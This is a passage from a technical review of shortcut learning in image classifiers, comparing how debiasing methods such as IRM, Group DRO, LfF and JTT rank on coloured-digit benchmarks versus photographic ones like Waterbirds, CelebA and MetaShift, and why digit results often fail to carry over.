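| Lower right | 9 | 6 and 7 |

The patch narrows eight classes to four, the digit narrows them to two, and the photograph identifies one. Each digit always comes with the same patch, so the patch adds no information beyond the digit. Du found that both a convolutional network and a fully connected network with ten hidden layers nevertheless used the patch first, then the digit, then the photograph.

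Background brightness can have the same effect as a patch. Du inverted the training images of 0 to 4, giving them white backgrounds, and left 5 to 9 on black. The network then consistently classified white-background images as 0 to 4 and black-background images as 5 to 9. When a digit appeared on the other group's background, the network usually chose a similar-looking digit from that group, such as 9 for 4 or 5 for 3.

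None of these training sets contained conflicting images, so the order may be less strict when the easy cue is sometimes wrong. Du also expects such a clear hierarchy to be hard to see outside synthetic data.

### Two colours at once

Li and colleagues made Multi-Color MNIST to test whether a method that removes one shortcut also removes a second. The left and right halves of the background have separate colours, each linked to the digit. In the main version, the left colour agrees with the digit in 99% of training images and the right colour in 95%.

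The left-hand colour conflicts with the digit in about 600 of the 60,000 training images. If the two colours are assigned independently, the right-hand colour still matches the digit in about 570 of these, leaving only about 30 images where both colours conflict with it. Giving more weight to images with a conflicting left-hand colour may therefore teach the network to use the right-hand colour instead of shape.

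The next table shows how far this happened. The last two columns give the reliance on each colour, which is the accuracy when only that colour agrees minus the accuracy when neither does. The BISE results come from De Moura Matos and colleagues, who also list a score for an earlier method by Nahon and colleagues that uses unbiased training data.

| Method | Only left agrees | Only right agrees | Neither agrees | Average of four groups | Effect of left colour | Effect of right colour |
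|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 27.5% | 5.2% | 57.4% | 91.9 points | 22.3 points |
| LfF | 4.7% | 98.6% | 5.1% | 52.0% | −0.4 | 93.5 |
| EIIL | 97.2% | 70.8% | 10.9% | 69.7% | 86.3 | 59.9 |
| PGI | 82.6% | 26.6% | 9.5% | 54.3% | 73.1 | 17.1 |
| DebiAN | 95.6% | 76.5% | 16.0% | 72.0% | 79.6 | 60.5 |
| BISE, weights unchanged | 88.8% | 44.5% | 7.7% | 60.3% | 81.1 | 36.8 |
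| BISE, then further training | 97.5% | 71.1% | 13.7% | 70.6% | 83.8 | 57.4 |
| Nahon and colleagues | 35.2% | 39.9% | 35.9% | 36.4% | −0.7 | 4.0 |

LfF is the clearest case of one shortcut replacing another. It removed the effect of the left colour, but the effect of the right colour rose from 22 to 94 points, and accuracy with neither colour stayed at 5%. Throughout training, its first network detected perfectly whether an image's left colour was aligned, but did no better than chance for the right colour. EIIL, DebiAN and both forms of BISE also reduced the left colour's effect and increased the right's, though less sharply. PGI reduced both, but its results varied a lot between runs.

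The averages overstate how well these methods read digits. If the two colours are linked to different digits and one is correct, the network only has to choose which of the two the shape resembles. A network that could always do this, but could not read a digit without a colour's help, would average about 75%. DebiAN's average is close to that, at 72.0%, but its accuracy is only 16.0% when neither colour helps.

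Nahon and colleagues' method has the lowest average but does best on images where neither colour agrees with the digit. If both test colours were random, such images would make up 81% of the test set, and their method would score about 36%, compared with about 29% for DebiAN.

When both colours agreed with the digit in 95% of training images, LfF's behaviour varied between runs. Its first network initially detected mainly the right-hand colour in two of three runs and mainly the left-hand colour in the third. Adding the second colour also made the task much harder for ordinary training. With a single background colour at the same 95% agreement, its accuracy on conflicting images was 55.1%, but with two colours it was only 26.0% on images where both conflicted with the digit.

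Robik Shrestha and colleagues made a version with seven shortcut cues, each agreeing with the digit 70% of the time. Each cue is weak alone, but together they are more informative. If they are independent, at least three of them indicate the right digit in about 97% of images. Li and colleagues report that LfF does best on this benchmark, although it had the lowest average of the methods they tested on Multi-Color MNIST. They attribute the difference to the cues' strengths, which are equal in Shrestha's version and unequal in Multi-Color MNIST.

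### Different tasks with the same name

Shrestha and colleagues call their seven-cue task Biased MNIST, a name Bahng and colleagues had already given to a one-cue task. "Colored MNIST" covers more variants. Lee and colleagues use it for a version with ten stroke colours, and Li and colleagues use it for both their stroke and background versions. Du mentions another version, by Michael Zhang and colleagues, with five background colours.

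The name "CMNIST" is still ambiguous in 2026. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists a worst-group accuracy of 78.5% and an average accuracy of 90.6% for Group DRO on "CMNIST". That dataset cannot be the original Coloured MNIST. The original has a quarter of its labels flipped, so no classifier can be expected to exceed 75% in its worst group, and one that reaches 75% there also scores about 75% on average.

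*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2026) uses "Colored MNIST" to test methods that train on unlabelled images from the test distribution as well as labelled training images. DebiAN and LfF do not train on those unlabelled images, so a higher score than theirs would not by itself show that a method is better.

The next table shows how two ideal networks would score on four of these tasks.

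| Task | Classes | Reported score | Colour-only network | Network that reads shape perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues | 2 | Accuracy with colour reversed | 10% | 75% |
| Lee and colleagues | 10 | Accuracy on an unbiased test set | About 10% | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | 10 | Average of aligned and conflicting accuracy | 50% | 100% |
| Garg and colleagues | Coloured digits | Worst-group accuracy | 0% | Above 75% |

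A score of 50% could therefore mean complete reliance on colour in one paper and substantial use of shape in another. Even results on nearly identical tasks can be misleading. For ordinary training on coloured strokes with 1% conflicting images, Lee and colleagues report 52.1% and Li and colleagues report 59.4%. These look similar, but the second would be only about 27% on Lee and colleagues' measure. Both groups used fully connected networks with three hidden layers, so network depth does not explain the gap.

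## Do method rankings on digit tasks hold for photographs?

Correction methods rank similarly on coloured digits and on some photographic benchmarks, but not on others. In one 2026 comparison, 13 methods rank in nearly the same order on coloured digits as on bird photographs, but in an almost unrelated order on pictures of pets and of cars. Rankings also differ among the photographic benchmarks, so the difference between digits and photographs explains only part of the mismatch.

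The claim that method rankings on digit tasks hold for photographs is easy to confuse with two others. One is that networks fail on photographs in the same way as on digits, and the evidence for this is strong. The other is that a method that helps on digits also helps on photographs, whatever its rank, and the evidence for this is mixed.

### The failure occurs in photographs too

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* lists results for ordinary training on two-class coloured digits and two standard photographic benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds, created by Sagawa and colleagues, contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the shortcut cue because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

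| Ordinary training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 12.9% | 97.3% | 94.9% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% |

The network does badly on the worst group in all three, but much less badly on the photographs, where it still gets about half or more of that group right.

On some photographic benchmarks, relying on a shortcut barely hurts accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in many popular tests of generalisation to new environments, no shortcut changes in a way that causes harm. Ordinary training often has the highest accuracy on these tests, much as in DomainBed. A method that removes shortcuts is therefore unlikely to show an advantage on them, even if it does well on digits.

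### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked which benchmarks are worth using to compare correction methods. They tested 22 methods using the software from *Change is Hard* (2023), which trained more than 10,000 networks and found that existing methods help with some kinds of shift but not others. For each method they tried 16 random settings, kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, and trained with it three times. The image networks were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet.

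Their first test is whether ordinary training does worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise there is no gap to correct. They measure the gap by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.

The second test is whether methods score differently on the benchmark, as measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.

A benchmark could pass both tests and still rank methods for the wrong reasons. The third test therefore checks whether its results agree with those of other benchmarks that pose a similar problem. This needs a measure of similarity, and Bell and colleagues propose a statistic called K:

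K = log [ P(Y | X, reweighted network) / P(Y | X, ordinary network) ].

X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group. The reweighted network is trained with each image weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so rare combinations of label and cue count as much as common ones. K is large if this network predicts the worst group's labels much better than the ordinary one does, and near zero if reweighting makes no difference.

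Bell and colleagues point out that correlation strength alone is not an adequate measure of similarity, because a greyscale network cannot use colour, however strong the correlation. K also depends on how easily the network can learn each cue. On modified versions of Waterbirds, K rose when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

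For the third test, they calculate the correlation r between the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks, then plot r against the pair's difference in K. If a benchmark is valid, r should fall as the difference grows. The test's score is the slope of this plot with its sign reversed, so 0.24 means that r falls by 0.24 for each unit of difference in K.

### How Coloured MNIST does

The table shows seven of the eleven benchmarks. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, to check their tests. ImageNetBG contains ImageNet photographs whose backgrounds are related to the classes.

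| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Score on third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

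Coloured MNIST does very well on the first two tests and less well on the third. Of all eleven benchmarks, it has the largest spread between groups, with a standard deviation of 35.68. That means a gap of 60 to 70 points between the aligned and conflicting groups, if the two aligned groups score alike and so do the two conflicting ones. Its spread between methods is the second largest, after CheXpert's. On the third test it scores 0.24, compared with 0.41 for Waterbirds, so similarity in K is a weaker guide to which benchmarks will agree with Coloured MNIST than to which will agree with Waterbirds.

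The top methods are almost tied: LISA has a worst-group accuracy of 71.09%, ReSample 70.99% and Group DRO 70.83%. Most of the spread of 22.45 must therefore come from methods that do far worse. Bell and colleagues warn that outliers can inflate a standard deviation. Coloured MNIST is good at separating methods that work from methods that fail, but these scores give little reason to prefer one leading method to another.

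The third test is the least certain of the three. Each line is fitted to at most ten other benchmarks, and a shallow slope could mean that K leaves out something important about the task, rather than that the benchmark is poor. Bell and colleagues still treat Coloured MNIST as valid, but they reject ImageNetBG, which fails all three tests.

They do not describe how they coloured the digits, but the results suggest two classes with a quarter of the labels flipped. The top scores are all just under 75%, the limit those flips would set. The reported K of 0.80 also fits. The two-bit model used earlier, with natural logarithms averaged over images, gives a K of about 0.71 if colour disagrees with the label in 20% of training images and 0.96 if it disagrees in 15%.

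In the original experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues specified only which environment each image came from. Here, methods are scored on worst-group accuracy and can use the colour of each training image, so the results are weak evidence of how well a method would find the shortcut by itself.

### Choosing a method for MetaShift

Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by calculating its K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best there. To test this, they treated each of eight datasets in turn as the new one.

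LISA was the best method on Coloured MNIST, the closest valid benchmark to MetaShift. It trains on blends of two images that share either a label or a shortcut cue, but not both. On MetaShift, LISA's worst-group accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 75.9% for Group DRO and 80.0% for ReSample, which draws images from every group equally often.

Choosing a method by Coloured MNIST therefore lost 7.7 points, by far the largest loss among the eight datasets. On each of the other seven, the method chosen from the closest benchmark came within a point of the better of two alternatives: the method with the best average over all benchmarks and the one with the best average over the valid benchmarks.

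The example is less damning than it looks, because LISA beat ReSample on the digits by only 0.10 points. If ReSample had scored higher with slightly better luck, choosing the top method on the digits would have given the best method for MetaShift. The digits were also not especially close to MetaShift. Their values of K differ by 0.62, and NICO++, a benchmark of everyday objects, plants and animals in varied settings, was almost as close, with a difference of 0.65.

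The procedure worked in the other direction. Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs, was the closest to Coloured MNIST, and LISA was the best method on both, though it was not the best on photographs of cats and dogs.

### Photographic benchmarks disagree with one another

Method rankings also differ between photograph benchmarks, so replacing the digits with photographs would not settle which method is best. Bell and colleagues used the scores published in *Change is Hard* and found that deep feature reweighting, the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++. Across all methods, results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, and results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

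A ceiling effect does not explain this. The methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with a spread of about six points on each.

Even on a single benchmark, the top-ranked method can differ between comparisons. Deep feature reweighting led on Waterbirds in the published scores, but LISA led in the table that Bell and colleagues compiled for their analysis. Small differences at the top of a ranking are hard to trust on any of these datasets.

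Most of the methods that did consistently well were simple ones that balance the groups. ReSample, reweighting, Group DRO and CRT combined high worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks. ReSample had the best average over the valid benchmarks, and it beat Group DRO, which ranked first when all benchmarks were counted, on six of nine datasets. An average over several benchmarks may therefore be a more reliable guide than first place on any one of them.

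### Thirteen ways to choose training images

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, ran every method themselves on all four datasets, which makes their comparison unusually clean. The datasets are coloured digits with a correlation strength of 99.5%, Waterbirds, MetaShift, and a set of car pictures called UrbanCars-B. Each method keeps 10% of the training images, and an ordinary network then trains on those.

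The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the worst-group accuracies of the 13 methods. A value of 1 means that the methods come in the same order on both datasets, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

| | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Waterbirds | | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| MetaShift | | | 0.78 |

Method rankings on coloured digits resemble those on Waterbirds, while rankings on MetaShift resemble those on UrbanCars-B. Using Waterbirds to choose a method for MetaShift would therefore work only slightly better than using digits. The MetaShift example of Bell and colleagues fits this pattern.

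Several of the methods use a score called EL2N, which is high for images that are hard for a network to classify.

| Worst-group accuracy | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 1.8% | 62.2% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Hardest images by EL2N | 52.7% | 88.1% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| D2 (EL2N with CLIP features) | 28.2% | 90.4% | 78.0% | 58.4% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 71.7% | 92.7% | 70.1% | 84.0% |
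| Fazla and Hashemi's method | 83.4% | 91.9% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Compared with a random choice, keeping the hardest images raises accuracy by 51 points on the digits and 26 on Waterbirds, but lowers it by 31 points on MetaShift and 23 on UrbanCars-B. A method that helps on digits can therefore do harm on photographs. On the digits, an image is usually hard because its colour conflicts with its label, whereas many MetaShift images are probably hard for other reasons, such as an animal that is difficult to see.

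D2 combines EL2N with a measure of how similar images are, using features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. It ranks seventh of 13 on the digits but second on MetaShift, so a researcher who screened methods on digits would probably have dropped it.

The order of the top methods mostly holds. Fazla and Hashemi's method ranks first on three of the four datasets and second on the other, Waterbirds. It trains a deliberately biased network, then a second network to learn what the first one missed, which gives each image separate difficulty scores for the shortcut cue and the core cue. Simple balancing, which takes equal numbers of images from each group and so requires group labels, ranks first or second on three of the four. New methods usually do well on the datasets their developers choose to report, so the result for Fazla and Hashemi's method is weaker evidence than the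 result for balancing.

### The same networks on digits, birds and dogs

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) also ran their own comparison in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, training a ResNet-50 on Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious. Spawrious is a set of AI-generated dog pictures in which each breed appears with particular backgrounds. In the hard version, each breed has two backgrounds in training, and the pairings change at test.

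The table shows worst-group accuracy. DANN trains the network's features so that a second network cannot predict an image's environment from them. CDANN does the same while taking the class into account.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | Spawrious (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 23.7% | 54.9% |
| IRM | 64.6% | 84.4% | 35.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 85.4% | 55.4% |
| CDANN | 21.0% | 84.7% | 48.2% |
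| Group DRO | 63.8% | 86.0% | 54.4% |
| eX2L, best version | 67.6% | 87.5% | 66.3% |

IRM gives the clearest reason not to assume that rankings on digits hold for photographs. It beats ordinary training by about 40 points on the digits and 60 on Waterbirds, but scores 20 points below it on hard Spawrious. CDANN does no better than ordinary training on the digits, where its three runs varied widely, but does almost as well as the other methods on Waterbirds.

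The existing correction methods can hardly be ranked on Waterbirds. Medina and colleagues tested six of them, including two not shown in the table, and the scores lie within about 1.5 points of one another, which is less than the variation between runs for some of the methods. Ordinary training scored 23.7%, far below the 62.6% listed earlier, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Medina and colleagues had changed Waterbirds to create several environments, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in other papers.

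The paper's own method, eX2L, is first in all three columns. It trains a second network to recognise the shortcut cue, makes heatmaps of the image regions each network uses, and penalises the main network when the two heatmaps overlap. This makes sense for a bird in front of a background, but it is less obvious why it should help on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

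Balanced batches may explain eX2L's results. In preliminary runs with ordinary random batches, this version of eX2L reached a worst-group accuracy of 5.4% on the digits and 53.4% on Waterbirds, measured on validation data. When every batch contained the groups in equal numbers, it reached 66.4% and 85.7%. The main comparison does not include ordinary training with balanced batches, so it cannot show how much the heatmap penalty adds.

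Medina and colleagues also screened 22 combinations and chose which versions of eX2L to evaluate by their results on Coloured MNIST and Waterbirds, so its first place on both is partly due to selection. Hard Spawrious is a fairer test of whether the method carries over. eX2L has a large lead there, about 11 points, but the standard deviation across three runs was 8.7 points.

### Tables that copy earlier scores

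Many recent papers list digit and photograph results side by side but take most of them from earlier work. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* does this in its main comparison of ten correction methods on Coloured MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA. All ten beat ordinary training on worst-group accuracy on all three datasets, which is good evidence that benefits can carry over from digits to photographs.

With ordinary training excluded, the rank correlation between methods' results on the digits and on Waterbirds is −0.02. It is 0.60 between the digits and CelebA, and 0.19 between Waterbirds and CelebA. On these figures, the digits would predict the ranking on CelebA better than Waterbirds would. But with only ten methods, even a correlation of 0.60 could be chance.

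One group of methods accounts for much of the disagreement between digits and birds.

| Worst-group accuracy | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEIA | 56.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| AFR | 53.5% | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 59.8% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GIC | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 90.6% | 89.3% |

The first three methods adjust only the network's final classification step. They are the three weakest corrections on the digits but among the best on Waterbirds. All three do better on Waterbirds than GIC, which infers the groups and then retrains the whole network, although GIC beats them on the digits.

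The same paper contains a more controlled example of a digit result that does not carry over to photographs. On Coloured MNIST, Group DRO reaches 73.1%, close to the 75% limit set by the flipped labels. On Waterbirds, flipping 20% of the training labels cut its worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 54.3%. Waterbirds has 3,498 training images of landbirds on land but only 56 of waterbirds on land. After the flips, about 700 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", alongside about 45 real waterbirds. If Group DRO forms its groups from the flipped labels, it concentrates on a group whose labels are almost all wrong. In Coloured MNIST the colour follows the flipped label, so only a quarter of the labels in any group are wrong.

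The order holds better in the table by Garg and colleagues. Their "CMNIST" has five classes, each a pair of digits with its own colour, and a correlation strength of 99.5%. Among the methods with scores on CMNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, Group DRO comes first on all three, Correct-n-Contrast second and ordinary training last. Correct-n-Contrast trains the network to give similar features to images of the same class that probably differ in their shortcut cue. Deep feature reweighting and ExMap beat Group DRO and Correct-n-Contrast on Waterbirds, but the table has no digit scores for them.

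The main exception is GEORGE, which finds groups by clustering a network's features. It scores 76.4% on the digits, about two points behind the leader, but only 53.7% on CelebA, where Group DRO reaches 89.3%. Garg and colleagues also used different networks for their own method, a small LeNet-5 for the digits and a pretrained ResNet-50 for the photographs.

Copied scores can also produce contradictory rankings of the same methods, depending on which earlier experiment supplied them. Garg and colleagues list Group DRO at 78.5% on coloured digits, ahead of every other method with a digit score in their table. Fazla and Hashemi, in a separate table of copied scores, list it at 58.7%, behind every other correction method. The rankings differ even though both datasets have a correlation strength of 99.5% and both tables give identical scores for Correct-n-Contrast, EIIL and GEORGE.

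## Which features of digit tasks make their results hard to carry over?

Wrong labels are the best-supported reason that digit results are hard to carry over. When researchers colour digits but leave the labels clean, ordinary training fails far less at a similar correlation strength, and IRM loses its advantage. Pretraining, the number of shortcut cues and how early a network learns those cues also matter in experiments that vary these factors. There is weaker evidence that results depend on planted cues being easy to separate from the digit, or on training environments differing in only one number. Moving from digits to photographs usually changes all of these factors at once, so we can't say how much each one contributes to the difference in results.

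### Cues that are easy to remove

Averaging the colour channels removes a digit's colour but keeps its shape, and covering the top half of a domino image removes the digit but leaves the photograph. Shortcuts in photographs can rarely be removed so cleanly, because texture lies on the surface of the object and the edge between an animal and its background is often hard to trace. A method that works by altering the shortcut should therefore do better on digits. Consistent with this, Darlow and colleagues' method scored 98.8% on coloured digits but 39.9% on photographs where the shortcut was image damage.

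A comparison on ImageNet supports the same conclusion. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, and that networks use it to recognise cartons. They then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images altered to weaken one shortcut at a time.

| Cue | How they measured reliance on it | Accuracy drop, ordinary training | Accuracy drop, altered images |
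|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Adding a watermark to every test image | 25.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Background | Swapping in backgrounds from other classes | 5.2 points | 4.7 points |
| Texture | Restyling the test images | 69.4 points | 64.0 points |

Altering the images removed 77% of the drop for the watermark, which lies on top of the picture as a patch does on a digit, but only about 10% for background and 8% for texture. The three drops are not measured on the same scale, and restyling also damages details of shape. Retraining only the last layer leaves the texture features in earlier layers unchanged. The comparison is suggestive, but a proper test would use one cue and vary only how much it overlaps with the object.

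### Cues that networks learn early

Several correction methods work without shortcut labels by using a network's early mistakes to find the images that conflict with the shortcut. JTT, for example, trains a network briefly, then trains again with extra weight on the images it got wrong. This works only if the network has learned the shortcut and little else by that point. Background colour is close to ideal for these methods, since networks trained on Biased MNIST fitted it within ten training steps.

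Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested the effect of a cue that takes longer to learn. Their dataset, SpuCoSun, has photographs of four kinds of scene, each with an object added by an image generator. In 98.5% of the training images the object matches the scene, such as sports equipment in a recreational setting. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version, but it can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball in the slow version, which makes the cue slower to learn. The images are otherwise identical.

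| Worst-group accuracy | Uses group labels in training | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | No | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | No | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | No | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 64.7% | 65.5% |
| PDE | Yes | 66.0% | 67.6% |

The slow cue harms ordinary training less than the fast one, but JTT and SPARE, which both infer the groups, do worse with it. The three methods that use group labels average 65.0% with the fast cue and 67.7% with the slow one. JTT goes from 1.5 points below that average to 11.9 below, and SPARE from 1.3 points above to 5.5 below. EIIL barely changes. Joshi and colleagues also checked the inferred groups and found that the methods put more of the conflicting images in the majority groups when the cue was slow.

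This is the best-controlled evidence for any of the causes, though it comes from one dataset. Even the slow cue was easier to learn than the scene, so a cue that networks learn alongside the core cue might cause more trouble. Results on digit tasks probably overstate how well methods like JTT and Learning from Failure will find shortcuts elsewhere.

### Wrong labels

"Invariant Risk Minimization", the paper that introduced IRM, gives a reason to expect less from the method on photographs. It closes with a dialogue between two fictional students, one of whom argues that most image classification tries to predict labels that people gave to pictures. Several people often label each picture, which makes the label close to a fixed function of the image. The link between image and label is then much the same across environments, and the other student concludes that ordinary training "has great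 chances of succeeding". They also discuss an exception, an X-ray labelled with the result of a biopsy on the same patient. That label does not come from the image, and its link with the image may vary between environments.

By this argument, Coloured MNIST is unlike most photograph datasets. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, agree that in most human-labelled datasets the core cue contains all the information in the image about the label. They mention blurred objects as a rare exception, since people may use the background to label them.

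They use a small example to show why clean labels leave IRM with little to work with. The core cue x₁ is 0 or 1, and the label always equals it. The shortcut x₂ is also 0 or 1 and usually agrees, at a rate that varies between environments. Consider classifiers that answer 1 when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > (w₁ + w₂)/2.

Every classifier with w₁ > |w₂| gets all the training examples right. It therefore has the lowest possible error rate in every environment, which satisfies IRM's condition even if the classifier uses the shortcut. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the classifier fails when the shortcut takes a new value at test, such as 5, because it then answers 1 whatever x₁ is. Adding more training environments of this kind doesn't help. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues prove that limiting how much information the features contain can solve the problem in linear tasks, if the core cue takes no new values at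 test.

Experiments on digits are consistent with this. IRM had no clear advantage over ordinary training in the clean-label version described earlier, and ordinary training can do well because shape predicts clean labels better than colour does. In *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), colour agreed with clean labels in 85% of training images and 15% of test images. An ordinarily trained network scored 82.8% at test, and 91.2% with the colour removed. In the original Coloured MNIST, the pooled training agreement is also 85%, but an ordinarily trained network scores 17.1% at test. The network and the exact rate of agreement at test also differ, but these are unlikely to explain a gap of 66 points.

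Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, varied the amount of label noise in both digit and photograph datasets. They trained many networks to fit every training label, including the wrong ones, then compared accuracy on the training distribution with accuracy on shifted data. On coloured digits with little label noise, networks that were more accurate on the training distribution were also more accurate on the shifted data. With more noise, the relationship reversed.

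The same thing happened with satellite photographs, where the shortcut was the region of the world. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 networks, some on clean labels and some with a label-noise rate of 50%. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean, but moved in opposite directions when networks had memorised noisy labels. In networks that stopped short of memorising the noise, the relationship was positive but weaker.

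They explain this with a theorem about linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier uses m features that have nothing to do with the label, with weights between τ and M in size. A shift in those features then misclassifies an example that the classifier had correctly labelled positive with probability at least

1 − exp(−m(τγ − C/m)² / (2σ²M²)).

Here γ measures how strongly the average shift opposes the weights, σ measures how much the shift varies, and C is the largest score the classifier gives to any example. The bound requires C to be at most τγm, and the bound approaches 1 as m grows if the other quantities stay fixed. Memorising wrong labels tends to increase m, because the classifier needs irrelevant details to tell the mislabelled examples apart.

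When tuning on photographs with clean labels, choosing the network with the highest validation accuracy tends to give one that also does well on shifted data, which favours ordinary training. On Coloured MNIST, the same method selects a network that uses colour. This difference comes from the wrong labels in Coloured MNIST, not the digits themselves, so photographs with many wrong labels, such as those collected automatically from the web, could behave more like Coloured MNIST.

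### Tests that reverse the cue

Reversing the colour cue at test time makes a failure look larger. On Coloured MNIST, every network's expected drop in accuracy from training to test is slightly more than twice what it would be if the test colours were random.

Which network performs better can also depend on the test. On the same task, a colour-only network beats one that reads shape perfectly whenever fewer than 25% of the colours are swapped. If a correlation in photographs weakens without reversing, removing the shortcut may lower accuracy. Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, note that a widely used satellite benchmark uses test images taken several years after the training images, without reversing any link between place and label.

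Reversal alone does not cause the collapse seen on Coloured MNIST. The clean-label experiment above also reversed the cue, but accuracy was only about 8 points lower than with the colour removed.

### Environments that differ in one number

The two training environments of Coloured MNIST have the same digits, class balance and label noise, so any feature whose correlation with the label differs between them must involve colour.

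In the two-bit model, the correlation between digit and label stays the same across environments, while the correlation between colour and label differs by 0.2. With 25,000 images in each environment, that difference is about 30 standard errors, so anyone who could measure the two cues separately would find the unstable one at once.

Zhou and colleagues list four conditions, any one of which makes it feasible to find the stable features:

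- The stable features are few enough to search for.
- A matrix comparing the environments has a clear gap between its stable and unstable directions.
- Simple statistics, such as correlations with the label, vary between environments for the shortcut features and stay constant for the core ones.
- Core and shortcut features are uncorrelated within each environment.

Zhou and colleagues say that Coloured MNIST roughly meets the condition on simple statistics. It does not meet the one on uncorrelated features, because digit and colour both depend on the label. In the two-bit model, the correlation between them is 0.3 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. Zhou and colleagues also count Waterbirds and CelebA among the easy cases, so by their account some photographic tasks are as tractable as digit tasks. They contrast all three datasets with benchmarks like those in DomainBed, where the changes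 are subtle and involve many features.

The number of ways a shortcut can vary also matters. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, environments are enough to identify the core features if they outnumber the independent shortcut directions. Colour has one direction, so two environments are enough, while a background described by 50 independent features would need 51 to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer may be enough if the background varies in a regular way.

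The amount of data needed also grows. For the same kind of model, the critical number of images per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (Eγ²),

where d is the total number of feature dimensions, k the number of core ones, E the number of environments and γ a measure of how much the shortcut's behaviour differs between environments. Halving γ quadruples the number of images needed. In the two-bit task k(d − k) is 1, and with 10 core dimensions out of 1,000 it would be 9,900.

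Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where an exhaustive search would find the core features from a reasonable amount of data, but no fast algorithm could if a certain assumption about computational hardness holds. They built these worst cases for the proof and do not claim that ordinary benchmarks resemble them.

Their experiments support the theory best on artificial data. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features that an algorithm found from 20% to 100%. Picking 4 of 20 features at random would give about 20%. On coloured digits with swap rates 0.4 apart, they varied the amount of data.

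| Test accuracy | 500 training images | 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Training that suppresses colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary training | 69.0% | 90.0% |

With four times as much data, IRM trails a model trained on greyscale images by 2 points instead of 10. Its lead over ordinary training also shrinks, from 3 points to 1.

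The photographic experiments do not isolate the effect of the environments. For CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" setting removed the shared link between shortcut and label, which makes the task easier for any method. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA rose from 76% to 89% for ordinary training and from 82% to 90% for IRM. IRM's lead fell from 6 points to 1, although it should have grown if IRM were using more informative environments. The support for the claim that digit tasks are special because their environments differ in only one number is therefore mostly theoretical.

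### Pretrained networks

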